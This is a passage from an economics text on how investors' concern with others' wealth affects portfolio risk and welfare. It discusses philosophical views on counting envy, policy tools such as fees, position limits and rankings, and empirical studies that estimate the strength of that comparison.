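A weak comparison does little harm because a small departure from the best portfolio leaves investors almost as well off. At λ = 0.3, investors lose 18% of the gain from investing rather than holding only cash. They lose half of it at λ = 0.41 and all of it at λ = 1/2. Above 1/2, they would do better to hold only cash.

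These figures assume that the client tolerates as much risk as the manager. A client who tolerates twice as much would want twice the manager's Merton portfolio, which is what the manager holds at λ = 1/2. Competition can therefore help clients whose manager is more cautious than they are.

Ratio comparison is less dangerous by this standard, because holdings stay finite. Investors with a risk aversion of γ = 5 lose all the value of investing at λ = 0.625, while those with γ below 2 keep some of it at any λ up to 1.

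The relative and absolute standards can give opposite answers, so whether comparison harms investors depends on whether their wish to do better than others should count. At λ = 1/2, a shared stock is worth $125 a year to investors by the relative standard and nothing by the absolute one. If their stocks are independent, they hold their ordinary Merton portfolios, and the two values are reversed.

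### Should a planner count the wish to be ahead?

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi argued that measures of social welfare should exclude preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He was a utilitarian who measured social welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and he held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. But he thought our duties to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. He still counted an envious person as a member of the moral community, but thought their envy should not influence society's aims.

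Harsanyi excluded envy even though he accepted that it might survive careful thought. He dealt with mistakes separately, by replacing preferences based on false beliefs, poor reasoning or strong emotion with those the person would have after such thought. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) objected that even setting aside rash or excited choices makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. Excluding envy goes further, since it overrides what people want even when they are calm and well informed. Harsanyi would answer that their wants still determine what is good for them, but not what others owe them.

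Yew-Kwang Ng would exclude more than Harsanyi. He argued that social evaluation should ignore any concern for other people's welfare, kind or malicious, that does not affect a person's own feelings. On this view, distress at falling behind could still count, but a wish for rivals to do badly would not.

Robert Frank argues that comparison should count because most of it is not envy. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) points out that people need a standard to judge almost anything. For example, a day at 60 degrees Fahrenheit feels cold in Havana in November and warm in Helsinki in March. Falling behind can also do practical harm. A job candidate in a cheap suit makes a worse impression when the others wear expensive ones, and a family that spends less than its neighbours on housing may have to send its children to a worse school. Frank argues that such harm meets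 John Stuart Mill's test, which lets the state restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

Frank supports this with data from 181 American school districts in 2000. He and two colleagues calculated the ratio of the earnings of a family at the 95th percentile to those of the median family. For each one-unit rise in this ratio, the median house cost about $38,000 more, after allowing for median income, the share of retired people and school spending. The link fits his argument but does not prove that inequality raised prices, because high earners may move to places where houses are already expensive.

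Harsanyi and Frank disagree less than they seem to. Frank concedes that if the costs were only psychological, it might be best to let people adjust, since compensating them could encourage complaints. He bases his case for policy on lost jobs and worse schools, which Harsanyi's exclusion of envy does not rule out.

Critics reply that this distinction is hard to maintain. An article in Mises Daily accepts that judging a house by its surroundings is not envy, but says that demanding to level other people's advantages comes close to it. Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, agree that some goods are scarce in Frank's sense, but argue that he overlooks private ways of limiting the waste and too readily assumes that people compare leisure and government services much less than other goods. The blog post *Against Makeup?* argues that if comparison justifies taxes, governments should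 perhaps also tax sport and cut education subsidies, since people compare both. Landes (2013), however, defends regulation in *Positional Concerns and Institutions*, arguing that positional concerns harm people both individually and as a group.

Whether comparison makes investors worse off depends largely on where λ comes from. A manager who will lose clients when others do better, or a saver who will have to bid against richer neighbours for a house, faces a practical loss. Harsanyi would exclude only the part of λ that comes from envy when judging welfare, but the formula X − λX̄ cannot separate that part from the practical one.

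### Taxes, position limits and rankings

In the earlier example of work and consumption, a planner would want 1,000 hours of work and set the tax rate at λ whether or not they counted the comparison in households' utility. When all households consume the same amount, counting it changes their utility from ln c to ln((1 − λ)c), which differs only by the constant ln(1 − λ).

Taxing investors is harder because they can offset a tax on gains by changing their trades. Suppose everyone trades one stock, and the government taxes gains, gives full relief for losses and shares the proceeds equally. Each investor then owns part of the average portfolio through the government, adjusts their own trades to account for it, and ends up holding as much stock as before. A yearly fee on the amount of stock held does reduce holdings, because it lowers the reward for holding more. If the government refunds the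 fee equally, a rate of λμ brings investors back to their Merton portfolios. At λ = 1/2, the fee is 2.5% and holdings fall from $10,000 to $5,000. The value of investing rises from $0 to $125 by the absolute standard, but falls from $125 to $94 by the relative one.

A position limit of $5,000 would have the same effect. The next table shows the holding each kind of planner would choose at λ = 1/2.

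| | Shared stock | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | $10,000 | $6,667 | $5,000 |
| Best if comparison counts | $10,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| Best if it does not | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

A planner who excludes comparison would limit holdings of a shared stock but not of independent stocks. A planner who counts comparison would limit holdings of independent stocks but not of a shared stock. If the stocks are partly correlated, both planners would set a limit. At λ = 1/2, the planner who counts comparison would set a stricter limit than the other planner if the correlation is below 2/3, and a looser one if it is above. In practice, a limit would also restrain investors who hold a lot of stock because they tolerate risk well, and a regulator cannot identify these investors from their holdings.

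Published rankings of funds may strengthen comparison. Suppose they raise λ from 0.3 to 0.5. With a shared stock, the value of investing falls from $102 to $0 by the absolute standard and stays at $125 by the relative one, so only a planner who excludes comparison would object. If the stocks have a correlation of 0.5, the value falls from $121 to $111 by the absolute standard and from $77 to $28 by the relative one, so a planner using either standard would have a reason to object. Both planners would have to weigh these losses against the help that rankings give clients in choosing a manager, which none of these models includes.

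## How strongly people and fund managers compare themselves

A regulator who judges investors by their absolute wealth needs a good estimate of λ, because the loss from comparison rises steeply with λ. It cannot be estimated from holdings alone, since greater risk tolerance can lead to the same portfolio as a higher λ. Economists have therefore used surveys, experiments and lotteries, and have studied how mutual funds change their risk during the year.

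### Why similar choices prove little

Peers may behave alike because they compare themselves with one another, but *Crowdsourcing Peer Information to Change Spending Behavior* also names socialising and common shocks as possible reasons. For example, neighbours may drive similar cars because they told each other about a good dealer, or because a new factory raised wages across the town.

Neighbours can strongly influence one another's purchases without rivalry. *Interpersonal Effects in Consumption* analysed the car purchases of all residents of two Finnish provinces over several years. People's purchases depended strongly on what their neighbours had bought, especially if those purchases were recent and close by. A district-wide boom would not explain why the nearest neighbours mattered most. Most of the evidence suggested that the influence came from shared information rather than envy.

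Even when people do not share shocks or information, comparing each person's choice with the group average does not reveal λ. Suppose every fund in one city holds $12 million of a stock and every fund in another holds $6 million. Across the two cities, a fund's holding then rises one for one with its city's average. Funds with λ = 1/2 and Merton portfolios of $6 million and $3 million would produce this pattern, but so would funds with λ = 0 and Merton portfolios of $12 million and $6 million. In 1993, the economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, because an observer who sees only that a person and their mirror image move together cannot tell which causes the other to move.

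Measuring λ requires a change that affects some members of a group directly and the others only through the comparison. The position limit in the earlier example was such a change. When the regulator capped half of the investors, the average holding fell by 2.67 and the uncapped investors cut theirs by 1.33. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.5, which was their λ. In real data, a lottery or a randomised experiment can provide a similar change.

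### Choices between imaginary societies

Surveys avoid the reflection problem by specifying both the respondent's income and everyone else's. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Someone who makes a ratio comparison is indifferent when 50/25^λ = 100/200^λ, which gives λ = 1/3. With an additive comparison, indifference gives λ = 2/7. About half chose the lower income, so the median λ was close to 0.3.

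A single question shows only whether a person's λ lies above or below one value. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, narrowed the range by asking 325 students at the University of Costa Rica a series of questions. For each question, the students chose which of two societies would be better for an imagined grandchild. In the first, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average was 360,000. The second had a lower average, and the grandchild's income varied from question to question. The income at which a student switched societies showed how much income they would give up for a better relative position.

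After Alpizar and colleagues removed the 13.5% of students whose answers were inconsistent, the mean λ was 0.45 for a ratio comparison and 0.40 for an additive one. But few students were near the mean, with λ below 0.1 for 44% and at least 1 for 31%. Some may have followed a simple rule, such as always choosing the higher income, to avoid a difficult calculation. Others may have wanted to see themselves as people who do, or do not, care about status.

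This split would matter in a portfolio game. If investors had equal risk tolerance and each cared about their own wealth minus λ times the others' average wealth, with λ averaging 0.40, they would hold on average 1.67 times their Merton portfolios of a shared stock. Those with a λ of zero would hold their Merton portfolio, while those with a λ of 1 would hold 2.67 times theirs. One could therefore use an estimate of the average λ to predict total demand for the stock, but not how much risk any particular investor takes.

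The students also compared themselves with others more for some goods than for others. In the ratio version, the median weight was between 0.5 and 0.75 for cars and housing, and below 0.25 for holidays and insurance. Frank's argument that people give up too much free time for visible goods depends on such a difference. However, about half of the Costa Rican students preferred having one week of holiday when others had none to having two weeks when others had four, or made an equivalent choice. Only 20% of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents did so. If people compare their free time nearly as much as their cars, the case for taxing earnings is weaker.

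Respondents in these surveys have nothing at stake in their answers. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is designed and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income rather than relative income. The claim about choices is hard to test because someone who takes a better-paid job gains in both real and relative income, unless the job also brings richer neighbours or colleagues.

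### Neighbours' earnings and happiness

*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) used Americans' reports of their own happiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The main sample contains 8,944 observations of married or cohabiting people, from interviews in 1987–88 and 1992–94. Luttmer matched these people with average earnings in their local areas of about 150,000 inhabitants. To keep local booms from affecting the results, he predicted each area's earnings from its mix of jobs and the pay for those jobs in other states.

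People with richer neighbours were less happy than others with the same income. The regressions use the logarithms of earnings and income, so dividing the effect of neighbours' earnings by the effect of a person's own income gives λ for a ratio comparison. The table shows how much the result depends on how own income is measured.

| Regression | Effect of neighbours' earnings | Effect of own income | Implied λ |
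|---|---|---|---|
| Actual local income, no other controls | −0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Predicted local earnings, full controls | −0.21 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| Same, with own income predicted from job | −0.28 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The value of 1.7 would mean that people became less happy when everyone's income rose by the same percentage. It is probably too high, because errors in reported income and controls such as the value of the home reduce the estimated effect of own income. To correct for this, the estimate in the last row uses household income predicted from the members' jobs. The 95% range for λ is still about 0.2 to 1.3 if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

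Luttmer also tested whether people in rich areas expect more before they call themselves happy. People with richer neighbours worried more about paying their bills and quarrelled more with their partners about money, which a change in the meaning of "happy" would not explain. But they scored no higher on average on a depression scale and did not report worse health. When Luttmer followed the same people over time, the estimate was similar but only weakly significant. For people who had not moved, it was too imprecise to be informative.

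The effect was equally strong among renters and homeowners. If richer neighbours did harm by bidding up housing costs, as in the earlier retirement example, renters should have suffered more, since most owners gain when their homes rise in value. The effect was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours. A direct dislike of being poorer than one's neighbours explains both results better than higher prices do.

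Other studies of happiness give weaker results. According to Luttmer, McBride found that the average income of people of similar age had a barely significant effect in one version and no significant effect in another. Oswald and Clark found a sizeable effect of average income in the state, but it could have been due to chance. Stevenson and Wolfers found a larger role for absolute than relative income.

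### When employees learn what colleagues earn

In 2008, the *Sacramento Bee* put the pay of California's public employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) e-mailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed all employees a few days later. The e-mail raised use of the site from 19% to almost 50%. Most of the new users looked up people in their own department.

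Among the 6,411 respondents in the main sample, satisfaction fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation for employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job. The share of these employees who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. If the e-mail affected only the employees it led to the site, the share rose by about 15 percentage points among them. Satisfaction did not change for employees who earned more than the median.

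Low-paid employees were displeased to learn that colleagues earned more, which supports the view that they compared themselves with colleagues. If they had instead used colleagues' pay to predict their own, they should have been pleased, because the news would suggest that a raise was possible. Only about a fifth of all employees answered the survey, and the e-mail about colleagues' pay made people slightly less likely to answer. The news itself was probably not the reason, because an e-mail about top administrators' pay reduced responses by about as much.

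The experiment does not give a value for λ, since it does not show how much extra pay would have made up for the lost satisfaction. Under X − λX̄, an employee should gain as much satisfaction from learning that colleagues earn less as he would lose from learning that they earn more by the same amount. The results better fit a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula in which people dislike being behind and do not react to being ahead. Card and colleagues also found that an employee's rank explained the response better than the size of the pay gap did.

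Dissatisfaction need not change how hard people work. Card and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Charness and Kuhn and by Bartling and von Siemens in which workers' effort depended strongly on their own wages but not on their co-workers' wages.

### A new car next door

Each week, the Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postcode and gives cash and a new BMW to participants who live there. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) uses these draws to study both groups. Because the draw is random, local booms and similar tastes can't explain a link between the prizes and how neighbours behave.

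In a 2010 version of the study, which the economist Chris Blattman quotes, having an immediate neighbour win raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by almost 7 percentage points. The household's main car was also half a year newer on average. Most of the winners had sold the BMW by then.

But the neighbours were no less happy, as Card and colleagues note. Dupor and Liu would describe this as keeping up with the Joneses without jealousy. Comparison may not be involved at all, since someone who has just bought a car can tell neighbours about models and dealers. If the happiness result holds more generally, people may imitate their neighbours without the loss of welfare that would justify a tax. However, the prizes were one-off luck, and people may mind more when a neighbour's earnings are permanently higher.

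### An investment that a friend also owns

A friend's purchase can show an investor that an investment is good, and it can also make the investor want to own the same thing. *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues, 2014) separated these two effects with the help of a Brazilian brokerage, whose brokers offered a new investment to 150 pairs of friends or relatives. The minimum stake was about half the median investor's monthly income.

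The broker called one member of each pair first. If that person wanted the investment, a lottery decided whether they could have it. The broker called the second person the same day and, at random, either did not mention the first person or reported both that person's decision and the lottery result. In the 78 pairs where the first person wanted to invest, the second person decided as follows.

| What the second person heard | People | Share who wanted to invest |
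|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the first person | 26 | 42% |
| The first person wanted it but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% |
| The first person wanted it and got it | 28 | 93% |

The first step, from 42% to 71%, measures learning, because the friend approved of the investment but did not own it. The second step, of 22 points, measures the added effect of the friend owning it. Investors who compare their wealth with a friend's would respond to that ownership by investing too, to match the friend's risk.

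The evidence for the second step comes from a small sample. In the last group, 26 of 28 people wanted to invest, and the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points. Ownership may also have made the friend's approval more convincing: 74% of those whose friend owned the investment said that the friend's decision had improved their opinion of it, compared with 57% of those whose friend had lost the lottery. But that difference could be due to chance, and ownership seemed to matter even among people whose opinion had not improved.

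In a later survey of those who wanted to invest after hearing that their friend owned the asset, 60% said that earning the same return as the friend was important, and 32% mentioned the fear of missing a return the friend might get. But 44% had looked forward to talking about the investment with the friend, which is a reason to own the same asset even without rivalry. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore show that a friend's ownership matters, but not how much of its effect comes from comparison. The friends and relatives in their experiment were also closer to each other than most investors are to their peers, and studies of co-workers have found smaller effects.

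### Traders who see the leader

Schoenberg and Haruvy, in *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, tested whether information about others is enough to raise prices. They ran 14 markets with 131 traders in total. Each share paid a random dividend in each of 15 periods and was then worthless, so its expected value fell steadily from 360 to 24 units. Traders earned money only from their own results. After every period, they saw either the largest or the smallest account in their market.

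| What traders saw | Markets | Average price | Largest excess over expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest account | 7 | 304 | 299 |
| Nothing about others | 2 | 235 | 161 |
| The smallest account | 7 | 194 | 129 |

The expected value averaged 192 over the 15 periods, so traders who saw the leader paid about 58% too much. Those who saw the trader in last place paid about the right price on average, although their markets also had bubbles. The difference between these two groups is statistically significant. Neither group differs significantly from the markets without information, but there were only two of these, both from an earlier experiment. It is therefore unclear whether seeing the leader raises prices, seeing the trader in last place lowers them, or both.

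The traders also rated their satisfaction with their results. At the end, each extra dollar they had raised the rating by 0.038 points, and each extra dollar relative to the trader they saw raised it by 0.024. These estimates give λ = 0.024/(0.038 + 0.024), or about 0.39. This weight is for comparison with the best or worst trader, not with the average. In a version that treats the two kinds of market separately, the gap to the best trader still mattered, but the gap to the worst had no significant effect.

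Rank had a separate and much larger effect. Knowing that they were first raised traders' satisfaction as much as earning another $47 would have, and knowing that they were last lowered it as much as losing $65. The average payment was less than $19. The $47 and $65 estimates are rough because only seven traders finished in each position, but they suggest that a formula based on the average misses part of what traders care about.

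Schoenberg and Haruvy could not trace the higher prices to individual trades. Neither leaders nor laggards differed significantly from other traders in how they changed their holdings. Paying traders for relative results has a clearer effect. James and Isaac found that experienced traders, who normally learn to avoid bubbles, kept producing them when only those with above-average results received a bonus. Such an experiment measures how people respond to a contract rather than how much they naturally compare themselves with others.

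Finance professionals may care about rankings more than students do. Michael Kirchler, Florian Lindner and Utz Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if it did not affect their pay. Students took more risk only when a high rank earned them money. Results from student traders may therefore understate the effect of rankings in the industry. The experiments cannot show whether working in finance makes people more competitive or attracts those who already like to compete.

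### Funds that are behind at mid-year

Mutual funds compete every calendar year for places in published rankings. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, asked whether funds that are behind take more risk to catch up, as the trailing manager did in the earlier tournament example. They studied 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. For each fund and year, they divided the volatility of returns later in the year by the volatility earlier in the year. This ratio tended to be higher for funds that were behind at mid-year than for those that were ahead, and the difference grew as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

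Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, looked for the reason in clients' behaviour. They estimated how the flow of new money into growth funds and growth-and-income funds varied with performance between 1982 and 1992. The relationship was nonlinear, so a fund could expect to attract more money by either raising or lowering its risk, depending on its return so far. They then compared the stocks that funds held in September and December, and found that funds changed their risk in the direction expected to attract more money.

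In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Jeffrey Busse (2001) disputed the first result. Volatility estimates based on a few monthly returns are imprecise, and they are biased when returns on successive days are correlated. Using daily returns, Busse found no sign that funds behind at mid-year raised their risk more than the leaders did. Chevalier and Ellison avoided the problems with monthly returns by measuring risk from the funds' holdings.

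The response may also change direction with market conditions. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that managers who were behind took more risk relative to the leaders when their jobs were safe, but less when their jobs were in danger. A study that combines good and bad years could therefore find no average effect even if managers cared about their relative results every year.

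These tests provide little evidence about the size of λ in the portfolio games, where investors with exponential utility and an additive comparison take the same risk whether ahead or behind. Even a large λ would therefore not affect how they change their risk at mid-year. Such a change shows instead that clients or employers reward certain positions more than others.

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Chevalier and Ellison reported that young managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor results. Young managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less risk specific to individual stocks, which is closer to the copying of peers in those games. They would behave this way if they compared themselves more strongly with their peers, but they may also have less information of their own and so less reason to invest differently.
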